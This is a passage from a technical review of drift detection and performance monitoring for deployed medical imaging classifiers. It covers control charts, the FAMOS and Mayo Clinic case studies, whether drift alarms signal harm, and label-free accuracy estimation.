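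But false alarms increase with the number of monitors. If each of RapidRead's 3,500 clinics had a weekly 3σ chart, the charts would produce about 490 false alarms a year. Widening the limits to about 3.6σ would reduce this to one a week across the network. In the earlier example, a new detector moved one clinic's weekly average by 5.5 times its normal variation, so the wider limits would still usually detect a shift that large.

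### Repeated patients and seasons

Repeated images of the same patient distort control charts as well as permutation tests. If the correlation between the four images in a mammography examination is 0.8, 100 images from 25 examinations provide about as much information as 29 independent images, and the standard deviation of the daily average is 1.8 times what a formula that assumes independence would give. A chart with 3σ limits based on that formula would raise a false alarm on about 10% of days, or 38 times a year. Averaging the images in each examination and calculating σ from those averages solves this problem.

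Inpatients who have an X-ray every morning also make consecutive days' images similar. This particularly affects a CUSUM, which adds up deviations in the same direction. A hospital can limit the effect by counting only one examination per patient in each period, or by setting the alarm threshold h from past days kept in their original order, which preserves the similarity between them.

Regular cycles can also trigger alarms. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) includes an interview with a clinical informaticist who reported drift within the week as well as between seasons, and allowed for both when setting thresholds. A 28-day window always contains eight weekend days, while a 30-day window can contain up to ten.

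Seasonal changes are harder to deal with. A reference set from October to December, like the one for MMC+, contains no summer images. A set covering the whole year mixes the seasons, so neither January nor July will match it. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier avoids these problems, but any scanner replaced between the two will also affect the result. Separating a seasonal pattern from a long-term trend takes at least two or three years of data, and by then a hospital may well have changed its scanners or its classifier.

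### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

FAMOS, the monitoring service that Luis and colleagues tested at two NHS trusts, processes images inside each hospital and shares only summary results. The researchers ran two commercial classifiers on stored chest X-rays to simulate live use. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average, but how long FAMOS takes to detect a real change remains unknown because the study included no change with a known date.

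At one trust, FAMOS marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. These may be useful warnings about individual images, but they are not evidence of drift. The researchers set the threshold using the same images, at a level that roughly 10% of them would exceed with or without drift.

To monitor the classifiers' outputs, FAMOS uses a CUSUM that adjusts for the patient's age and sex. A model first estimates the probability p of a positive output for each patient. The chart then adds the logarithm of how much more likely the actual output would be if the odds of a positive had doubled:

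- For a positive output, it adds ln[2/(1 + p)].
- For a negative output, it adds ln[1/(1 + p)].

If p is 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If p is 30%, a positive adds only 0.43, because positives are expected more often. An increase in older patients alone should therefore not cause an alarm. A second chart is used to detect a halving of the odds.

The charts gave four signals. One classifier flagged more cases of a certain lung opacity than expected, and fewer of two features of the aorta. The other flagged more masses in the centre of the chest. Luis and colleagues set a 5% chance of a false alarm for each chart over the study, without correcting for the number of charts. Two products with 20 findings each would need 80 charts to track both increases and decreases, which would produce four false alarms on average. All four signals could therefore be due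 to chance.

The results for images and outputs come from only one trust because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the team tried to extract the other trust's data too late. A hospital that wants to investigate a slow change needs to keep these records for years. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

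Cook and colleagues describe monitoring in routine use at the Mayo Clinic, where 17 algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week. These algorithms outline organs or process images and do not diagnose disease, so this experience applies only partly to classifiers. The team monitors them on three timescales:

- **Daily:** Software emails IT staff about technical failures and high memory use.
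- **Weekly:** The team checks the number of runs, failures, image settings and patient characteristics. An alert also appears when a new scanner model or a value outside the previous range occurs.
- **Yearly:** The team reviews each algorithm and asks its users for feedback.

The weekly counts showed that the two algorithms described earlier had stopped receiving images. They also showed an unusually large number of responses from radiologists to one algorithm's results. A new user had been responding to the wrong algorithm, and the team improved its training material.

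A more gradual problem took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024, but the failures staff reported each seemed different. At the annual review, the team compared successful and failed runs and found that many of the failures involved new photon-counting CT scanners. Images from these scanners often had more pixels and thinner slices than the algorithm could handle, and this caused the failures, rather than the scanners themselves.

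These failures mattered because specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries from scratch, compared with 19 minutes to correct the algorithm's outline. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began work on a new model. Cook and colleagues give no count of false alarms, so it is hard to judge how much staff time their monitoring takes. Simple counts revealed most of the problems they describe, without any analysis of image embeddings.

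### Who acts on an alarm

At the Mayo Clinic, IT staff receive the technical alerts and the problem reports, which a ticketing system sorts by severity, while the team that developed the algorithms investigates changes in the data. For the MRI routing problem, they also needed help from the technologists who operate the scanners. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that the original developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians work together to find the cause of an alarm. For a commercial classifier, the hospital also needs the vendor's help because it usually cannot examine or change the model itself.

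Many hospitals have no such arrangement. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and found that often nobody was responsible for monitoring tasks. One expert described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, 10 of whom were not yet monitoring their AI because many of their projects were at an early stage.

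Some hospitals decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. PACS-AI, an open-source platform installed at six Canadian hospitals, tracks differences in performance between groups of patients and changes in calibration. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026), if a measure crosses its limit, the hospital retests the model without showing its results to doctors, and returns to an earlier version if the problem remains. Luis and colleagues describe a Stanford framework by Keyes and colleagues that places monitoring of system integrity, performance and clinical impact under formal governance.

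### Legal duties and accreditation

US law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. These reporting duties do not require hospitals to run drift tests. The FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, although Merkow and colleagues write that the agency mandates adaptive oversight of AI devices. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data on devices in use. The AI Act will add monitoring duties for providers and users of high-risk AI once those rules take effect for medical devices.

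Professional accreditation may have a more direct effect on hospitals. On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) describes it as the first in the world. The programme covers governance, deployment and monitoring, and will begin with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The college planned to retire an earlier designation, ARCH-AI, once accreditation began, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. The American College of Radiology (2026) has also approved a practice parameter for imaging AI and set up Assess-AI, a registry that helps radiology practices monitor the performance of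 their AI.

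## Whether a drift alarm means worse performance

When a drift alarm goes off, the classifier's performance may have fallen, stayed the same or improved. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, distinguish three questions that are often confused when people talk about "drift": whether the images changed, whether the change affected the classifier's outputs, and whether a specified performance measure fell. A hospital can answer the first from the images and the second from the classifier's scores, but it needs labels to answer the third.

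The table applies these questions to some of the changes described earlier.

| Change | Do the images change? | Do the scores change? | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More men among the patients of a pneumonia classifier | Yes | Hardly | None, if it reads men's and women's X-rays equally well |
| A software update that raises every score | Yes | Yes | AUC stays the same, but specificity falls |
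| A new lung disease that the classifier cannot distinguish from healthy tissue | Yes | No | The classifier misses the new patients |
| Radiologists revise their criteria | No | No | Worse when measured against the new criteria |

Stable scores therefore do not prove that a classifier is safe. Anyone reporting performance also needs to say which measure they used, because the software update lowers specificity without changing the AUC.

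*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) defines a shift as harmful if R_prod > R_dev + ε, where R_prod and R_dev are the average losses in production and development, and ε is a tolerance the user sets in advance. Any other shift is benign, including one that lowers the loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than covariate shift from prevalence shift. This is sensible for deciding whether to intervene, but the choice of remedy still depends on the type of shift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of monitoring methods, found that most research concentrates on detecting shifts without assessing their effect on performance.

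### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

The arrival of COVID-19 is a good test because it clearly changed the images. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken from January 2016 to December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Ontario. In March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, suddenly became frequent. Fewer patients also came to hospital with other conditions.

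The researchers fine-tuned a network on 10,000 of the hospitals' X-rays from 2016 to report 14 findings. To detect drift, they described each image by the classifier's 14 scores and 512 numbers from an autoencoder. They used MMD to compare 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

This combined test raised an alarm, after a delay, for both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but the AUC averaged over the 14 findings hardly changed. The delay was partly because a 30-day sample fills with new images only gradually. The researchers also had to extend the 30-day period when it included too few patients.

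The level AUC means only that, on average, the classifier ranked X-rays about as well as before for the 14 findings it was trained to detect, which did not include COVID-19. Software extracted the labels for those findings from radiologists' reports, so the measured AUC could be wrong if the outbreak changed how radiologists wrote their reports or how accurately the software processed them.

### How many images the alarm needed

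Kore and colleagues also created artificial drifts by replacing part of the new sample with patients from a single group. With 500 images in each set, replacing up to half the sample with men never brought the p-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 0.05 only after they had replaced 40% of the sample. If half the patients were men to begin with, that replacement would raise the share of men to 70%.

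Four thousand images is about a month of X-rays in this study, but an average RapidRead clinic would need two and a half years to collect that many. Five hundred images were enough to detect the COVID-19 shift, so the pandemic probably changed the X-rays far more than a large change in the proportion of men would.

The choice of embedding probably explains some of this low sensitivity. Roschewitz and colleagues used MMD on embeddings from other networks and needed only 1,000 images to detect a change about as large as the biggest one Kore and colleagues tried.

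Increases in some patient groups were much easier to detect than increases in others. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, although this only raised their share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, it took 30%, which raised their share from 62% to about 73%. Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because inpatients, the largest class of patient, were easier to detect than outpatients. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern and warn that a monitor may protect some groups better than others.

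### Losses hidden in an average

An average over 14 findings can hide a serious loss in one of them. If the AUC for pneumothorax fell by 0.14 and the other 13 AUCs stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. If some of the others rose, the average might not fall at all.

When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures, including AUC and the Brier score, changed by less than 3%, while F1 for some single findings changed more. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged images that have the finding. It depends on prevalence, so some of these changes may only reflect a difference in how common the findings were at that site. The researchers also found results for single findings very noisy and tiring to follow.

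At Massachusetts General Hospital, Merkow and colleagues followed nine findings separately through the pandemic. The AUC for an enlarged heart fell sharply and stayed low, while the AUC for lung opacity improved from May 2020. The table compares monitoring windows in which their drift measure, MMC+, was below its alarm limit with those in which it was above. For each group, it gives the share of windows in which the AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its pre-pandemic average.

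| Finding | AUC in its normal range, no alarm | AUC in its normal range, alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 85% | 81% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high drift value is a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. That change can be for better or worse, and performance on lung opacity rose above its normal range. "Sensitive" overstates the result for enlarged heart, whose AUC was outside its normal range in 29% of the windows without an alarm. The normal ranges may also be too narrow, because they come from overlapping windows within only three months. Nearly all the windows with an alarm followed a single event, so the table is roughly a comparison of performance before and after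 March 2020.

The classifier got worse at detecting an enlarged heart, possibly because more of the X-rays were taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. According to the image headers, the share of these views rose from less than 20% at first to over 40% by mid-2020. The AUC fell as their share rose, though much else changed in the same months.

### Changes that the final layer ignores

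Badea and colleagues explain algebraically how a drift alarm can be correct without indicating worse performance. The final layer of a typical classifier computes a raw score, z = Wh + b, by multiplying the numbers in an image's embedding (h) by fixed weights (W), summing the results and adding a constant (b).

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the score is z = 2h₁ − h₂. An image with the embedding (3, 1) scores 5. A new scanner then adds 1 to the first number and 2 to the second, so the embedding becomes (4, 3). The score is 2 × 4 − 3, which is still 5. This works for every image, because the change adds 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 to the score. In general, a change δ has no effect on the score if Wδ = 0:

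W(h + δ) + b = Wh + Wδ + b = Wh + b

Every embedding has moved, so a two-sample test on the embeddings should raise an alarm, even though every prediction and performance measure is unchanged.

If an embedding has two numbers and the final layer computes one score from them, the embedding can change in only one direction without changing the score. The two networks that Badea and colleagues studied have embeddings of 1,024 numbers. These can change in 1,019 independent directions without changing the scores for the five findings in the study.

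To construct harmless changes, the researchers started with v, the direction in which the reference embeddings varied most, and removed the part that affects the scores:

δ = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The symbol ⁺ stands for a generalised inverse, which in the small example is division by 5. Starting from v = (1, 0), the formula gives δ = (0.2, 0.4), and 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 is again 0.

They added such changes to the embeddings of 2,000 chest X-rays, at three strengths in each of two networks, while preserving all of each network's outputs, not just the five in the study. An MMD test detected all six changes when run on the embeddings, reduced to 64 numbers, but none when run on the raw scores for the five findings. The largest change in any output was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

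This proves that an embedding alarm can occur without harming performance, but not that this happens often. The researchers edited the embeddings directly, and a real scanner would be unlikely to change only the directions that don't affect the final layer's output.

### Thirty altered versions of the same X-rays

In a second experiment, Badea and colleagues altered the X-rays themselves in ten ways, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a covered patch in the centre, each at three strengths. Across both networks, the embedding test raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the score test for 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised false alarms in only one or two of every 30 windows.

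For the median alteration, about 87% of the movement in the embeddings, measured by squared distance, lay in directions that the final layer ignores. The other 13% was about 26 times what a random direction would give, so these alterations affected the scores far more than arbitrary changes of the same size would. Most of the movement that the embedding test could detect was nevertheless irrelevant to the five findings.

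These results don't show that 52% of the alterations were harmful or that the other 48% were safe. Each test compared only 200 images with 200, so the score test could easily miss a real change. When the researchers added a constant to the raw scores, the score test detected only three of six such changes, while the embedding test detected five. The embedding test raised no alarms for six harmless changes that lay outside the 64 numbers it kept, and it could miss a harmful change there in the same way.

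### Which signal predicts the size of the loss

A drift alarm gives only a yes-or-no answer, but the size of a change might predict the size of the performance loss. To test this, Badea and colleagues fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of alteration in one network and used it to predict the loss from the tenth kind in the other network. The table shows the ratio of the formula's average error to the average error from always guessing the mean loss of the other nine kinds. A ratio below 1 means the formula predicted the loss better than that guess.

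| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Loss of AUC | Loss of F1 at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the average scores | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on the scores | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Movement of the average embedding | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on the embeddings | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The movement of the average scores was the best predictor of harm as measured by the Brier score, but it predicted AUC loss worse than guessing would. An alteration that raises every score by the same amount moves the average and usually worsens the Brier score, but leaves the AUC unchanged. Large movements tended to accompany large AUC losses, but the formula predicted the size of those losses badly for a new kind of alteration.

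MMD on the embeddings predicted AUC loss best, but MMD on the scores was almost as good. For AUC, measuring more than the average score therefore seems to matter more than the choice between embeddings and scores. The results for AUC and F1 are less certain than those for the Brier score, because the researchers tested whether each signal did significantly better than simple baselines only for the Brier score.

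The two networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on the X-rays in this study. Both fell below the minimum of 0.75 set in advance, but the researchers kept them and disclosed the decision. A poor classifier has less performance to lose, so the ranking of signals might differ for a better one. The algebra holds for any classifier with this kind of final layer.

Badea and colleagues repeated the experiment with two networks of different designs, each with an AUC of about 0.77. Again, the embedding test detected all six harmless changes and the score test detected none. But this time the embedding signals predicted the rise in the Brier score much better than guessing, so their failure to do so in the main experiment may be specific to the networks used there.

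### How realistic the alterations are

Changing an image's brightness or blur is a poor way to simulate a change of scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest X-rays from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on X-rays from another's, matching the two sets for age and pneumonia. Performance fell substantially when classifiers trained on other manufacturers' images were tested on Philips images, but it improved when classifiers trained on Philips images were tested on IDC images.

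Simple alterations of the original X-rays underestimated the loss in performance and missed the improvement. Even with sharpening, the best of these alterations, the estimated changes in performance had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real changes. The correlation was 0.93 for images from a generative model, which converted each X-ray to look as if the other machine had taken it. That model was trained on images from both machines, so a hospital could not use this method until it had images from the new scanner.

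The alarm rates of 97% and 52% are therefore weak evidence of how often the tests would respond to real equipment changes. The signals could also rank differently under those changes.

### Two new scanners with opposite effects

The clearest example of a large shift that did not reduce performance came from differences between real scanners. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou tested PathGen-CLIP, a foundation model that classifies a patch of tissue by comparing it with short descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. Their reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. Two other hospitals each used a different type. Half the patches from every hospital showed a tumour.

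| | Hamamatsu site | Philips site |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to normal variation | About 25 times | About 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The two sites had shifted about equally as measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The site where the model performed better was twice as far from the reference as the other site when measured by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Guan and Zhou call input shift "unsigned" because its size does not indicate whether performance will rise or fall.

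Guan and Zhou's confidence index measures how far the scores lie from 50% on average. The scores clustered around the threshold at the Hamamatsu site and spread out at the Philips site, so the index moved in the same direction as the AUC. This is consistent with Badea and colleagues' conclusion that scores contain information about harm to performance that a large shift in the embeddings may not. But Guan and Zhou drew the 20 batches for each site from the same images, so the evidence covers only two scanners and one model. A classifier that became confidently wrong would also have a high index.

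### Reasons to keep image alarms when performance is level

If labels take weeks to arrive, a drift alarm based on the images may be the only early warning of worse performance. Kore and colleagues suggest using such an alarm to decide when to pay for a new round of labelling. A hospital that already tracks performance still has reasons to monitor the images for drift.

An audit may miss a drop in performance if the audited cases no longer represent the patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. Suppose 8% of the classifier's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women. The audit gives an overall rate of 9.2%, under the hospital's limit of 10%. If the mix reverses to 90% women, the true rate becomes 18.8%, but the audit still gives 9.2%. A test on all incoming images could reveal the change, and the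 hospital could then correct its sample.

Automatic labels can drift along with the images. If software extracts the labels from reports, a new patient group or reporting style may change the errors it makes, and a stable AUC is then not reliable evidence of stable performance. In that case, a drift alarm is a reason to check the labels.

Changes in the images can also help explain a performance loss that labels have already revealed, as the change in views did for the enlarged heart. Input monitoring detects some failures that no performance measure would show. When the two Mayo Clinic algorithms stopped receiving images, they produced no new results to score.

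### Reasons not to act on an image alarm alone

Withdrawing PathGen-CLIP whenever the MMD reached 25 times its normal level would have taken it out of use at the site where it worked better than before. Retraining or recalibrating takes time and money, and it can make a working classifier worse. In the winter example, score alignment removed the flags from patients who had pneumonia. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of pathology AI in practice, treats retraining as an option once staff have found the cause of a shift, not as an automatic response.

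More selective detectors raise fewer alarms about harmless shifts, but they still raise some. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a detector designed to respond to shifts that harm performance, for models that use tabular data. In one experiment, the researchers either rotated the boundary between two classes, which caused errors, or moved the data along the boundary, which did not. The detector raised no alarm when the data moved a small distance along the boundary, but it did when the data moved farther. It also raised false alarms on some real datasets.

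Badea and colleagues recommend matching the response to the evidence. If the embeddings have changed but the classifier's scores have not, staff should check the scanner settings, image processing, mix of devices and routing. Recalibrating the classifier or returning to an earlier version needs further justification, such as a change in validated output signals, labels that show a loss of performance, or a rule the hospital set beforehand. This is reasonable, as long as nobody takes unchanged scores as proof that performance is unchanged.

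The Mayo Clinic's alerts for new scanner models and unusual settings already work somewhat like this. Cook and colleagues may extend the normal range once there is evidence that the algorithm performs adequately under the new conditions.

Such responses need planning. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that specify each measure, when staff should review it, who must act on a change and what they should do. But Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release.

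The most direct way to follow up an alarm is to label some recent images and test whether the shift is harmful, as Podkopaev and Ramdas define harm. The earlier classifier's error rate rose from 8.85% to 14.8% when bedside X-rays became more common. A hospital that tolerates a rise of two percentage points would accept an error rate of up to 10.85%. If experts label 500 randomly chosen production X-rays and find 74 errors, the estimated error rate is 14.8%, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 12.2%. Because that limit is above 10.85%, the shift is harmful.

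This calculation treats the development error rate as exact and is valid for a single check. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for uncertainty in the development error rate, and use confidence limits that remain valid however often the hospital checks the results. Their test raises an alarm only when the lower limit on the production error rate exceeds the upper limit on the development error rate by more than the tolerance. It therefore needs more labels, but it can run continuously as they arrive, and it does not assume the shift is a covariate or prevalence shift.

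## Estimating performance without new labels

When labels take weeks to arrive, a hospital can still estimate a classifier's performance from the scores it gives to new images. If the scores are calibrated, nine in ten X-rays that score 0.9 show pneumonia, so each one the classifier flags has a 10% chance of being an error. Adding up the chance of error for every image gives the expected number of errors, but not which results are wrong.

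### Expected counts from the scores

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores five new X-rays.

| Score | Flagged? | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected total | | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

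The estimated sensitivity is 2.3/(2.3 + 0.4), or 85%, and the estimated specificity is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.7), or 70%. The estimated accuracy is (2.3 + 1.6)/5, or 78%, which is also the average confidence, where confidence is the score of a flagged image or one minus the score of an unflagged one. With only five images, the true figures could be very different. For example, there is a 27% chance that all five results are correct. With thousands of images, chance matters much less than whether the scores are calibrated.

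The method assumes that the scores are still calibrated on the new images. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays score 0.9 for pneumonia and the rest score 0.1. The estimated accuracy is then 90%. Radiologists later tighten their criteria, and only 60% of the X-rays that score 0.9 now count as pneumonia. True accuracy falls to 84%, and the share of flagged X-rays with pneumonia falls from 90% to 60%. The estimates do not change, because the images and scores are the same.

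Calibration drifts in practice. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but their calibration got worse.

### A confidence threshold fitted on old images

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose estimating accuracy with a confidence threshold fitted on labelled development images. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of those images. The method finds the threshold that 90% of them exceed, say 0.65. If only 82% of the new images exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 82%. Consistent overconfidence does not inflate the estimate, because it raises the threshold too.

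This method assumes that the share of images with confidence below the fitted level still matches the error rate. The mammography software update described earlier breaks this assumption. Raw scores followed a bell curve centred on 0 for healthy women and on 2 for the 1% with cancer, and the classifier flagged scores above 1. In the table, confidence is the distance between a score and that threshold.

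| Rise in every score | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 17% | 84% |

When the scores rise by 0.5, the estimated accuracy falls less than half as much as the true accuracy. With an extreme rise of 2, the estimate returns to its old level because the classifier now misclassifies most healthy women with high confidence.

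Garg and colleagues compared several methods on non-medical data. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after they calibrated each network on old images. The method in the last column estimates the error rate as the rate at which two networks trained on the same data disagree.

| New images | Average confidence | Fitted threshold | Disagreement of two networks |
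|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs from other collections | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Satellite photographs | 12.8 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Living things, subtypes seen in training | 10.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 | 23.5 |

The fitted threshold was the most accurate in every comparison, but its error nearly tripled when the photographs showed subtypes absent from training. A veterinary classifier that starts to receive images of unfamiliar breeds might have the same problem.

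### Recalibrating for the new mix of images

A change in the mix of images can make a classifier's scores miscalibrated. Suppose 70% of development X-rays that score 0.7 show pneumonia, but the share is 71% for X-rays taken in the department and 50% for those taken at the bedside. If bedside X-rays rise from 5% to 40% of the images with that score, the share with pneumonia falls to 63%. The average-confidence calculation would still use 70% for each of these images.

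Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with importance weights. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, describes the steps:

1. Calculate an importance weight for each development case.
2. Use the weighted, labelled development cases to refit the curve that turns scores into probabilities.
3. Pass the production scores through this curve and add up the expected counts as before.

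In the example, step 2 would lower a score of 0.7 to 0.63. On more than 900 combinations of US census data and model, the method estimated accuracy, F1 and AUC better than the alternatives. Weights are much harder to estimate for images than for census records, which have a few dozen columns at most.

Weighting assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same and that every kind of new image also appeared in the development data. When the radiologists tightened their criteria, the images did not change, so every weight would be 1 and the estimated accuracy would stay at 90%, even though actual accuracy fell to 84%.

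Garg and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. Without assumptions about the classifier, the old labelled data and the new images determine its accuracy only if they also determine the new P(Y|X). For example, the hazy pattern described earlier could have become twice as common because of a covariate shift or because prevalence rose from 4% to 20%. A classifier that flags every hazy X-ray would have a sensitivity of 69% in the first case and 50% in the second, although the images are the same in both.

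### Tests on chest X-rays

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested label-free estimates on three public collections of chest X-rays, two American and one Spanish. They trained a separate classifier on each collection for each of three findings: fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then estimated each classifier's performance on the other two collections and compared the estimates with the performance calculated from the labels.

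Fitting one confidence threshold for flagged images and another for unflagged ones makes it possible to estimate measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 new X-rays, and 70% of these exceed the threshold for flagged images. The estimate is then 140 true positives and 60 false positives. If 95% of the 800 unflagged X-rays exceed their own threshold, the estimate is 760 true negatives and 40 false negatives. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 140/180, or 78%.

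A third approach subtracts the fall in average confidence from the accuracy measured in development. If accuracy was 88% and average confidence falls from 95% to 92%, the estimate is 85%. Flühmann and colleagues made a version with separate corrections for flagged and unflagged images. The table gives the average error on the other collections, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged images with the finding |
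|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected counts | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 47.6 |
| One fitted threshold | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| Two fitted thresholds | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| Fall in confidence, one correction | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| Fall in confidence, two corrections | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

Flühmann and colleagues' methods estimated sensitivity with an average error of 10.5 points, so a hospital using them could not tell whether sensitivity had stayed at 80% or fallen to 70%. Their conclusion that the methods reliably predicted clinically relevant measures is therefore too generous for sensitivity. They also did not compare the estimates with a baseline that assumes performance has not changed, so it is unclear how much the estimates add.

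Expected counts were off by 47.1 points for the last column even on new images from the same collection, so the shift did not cause that failure. The researchers attribute it to poor calibration. When a finding is rare, this problem has little effect on the accuracy estimate. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 1,000 X-rays with an average score of 0.7, which implies that 14 have the finding. If only six do, the last column is off by 40 points but accuracy by only 0.8 points. Calibrating the flagged and unflagged scores separately made the probabilities much better overall but did not consistently improve the estimates.

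In a second experiment, the researchers added two white bars to some X-rays. During training, the bars appeared in 80% of the images with fluid and 20% of those without, so the classifier learned to rely on them. When the researchers weakened or reversed this link in the test images, the classifier's performance fell by more than the estimates did.

Flühmann and colleagues call this a covariate shift, but it also changes P(Y|X) for ambiguous images. When the anatomy alone leaves an even chance of fluid, an X-ray with the bars has an 80% chance of fluid under the training pattern but a 20% chance if the pattern reverses. This change probably contributed to the overestimates.

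All the methods struggled when only prevalence changed. The single-threshold and single-correction methods correctly estimated that sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same, but they poorly estimated the share of flagged images that had the finding. Methods that estimate the separate counts tracked that share better, but wrongly estimated that sensitivity and specificity had changed. A hospital would therefore need to know what kind of shift it has before choosing an estimator, and Flühmann and colleagues recommend identifying the shift as well as estimating performance.

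### Ranking models for a new hospital

Ranking several models may be easier than estimating the accuracy of one. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six foundation models by how well they would detect pneumonia in the Spanish PadChest collection, using labels only from American hospitals.

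One method ranks models by first grouping the new X-rays by the score each model gives them. For each group, it trains two small classifiers on that group mixed with labelled old X-rays, labelling the whole group as pneumonia for one classifier and as pneumonia-free for the other. If nearly all the X-rays in the group belong to one class, the classifier trained with the correct label does much better on other labelled old X-rays. Models whose scores produce such groups rank higher.

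When the researchers trained a small classification layer on top of each model, the new method put only one pair of adjacent models in the wrong order, whichever American collection supplied the labels. Ranking the models by their AUC at the old hospital gave a perfect order when 7,506 labelled X-rays were available for the comparison, but with only 50, the new method did better for all three collections. The new method cannot show whether even the best model is good enough to use.

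### Classifiers trained to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for images on which the training data do not settle the answer. Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier of the same kind as the deployed one. It must still classify the labelled training images correctly, but should contradict the deployed classifier on as many of the new images as it can.
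2. Set aside the new images on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Use up to five classifiers in all.
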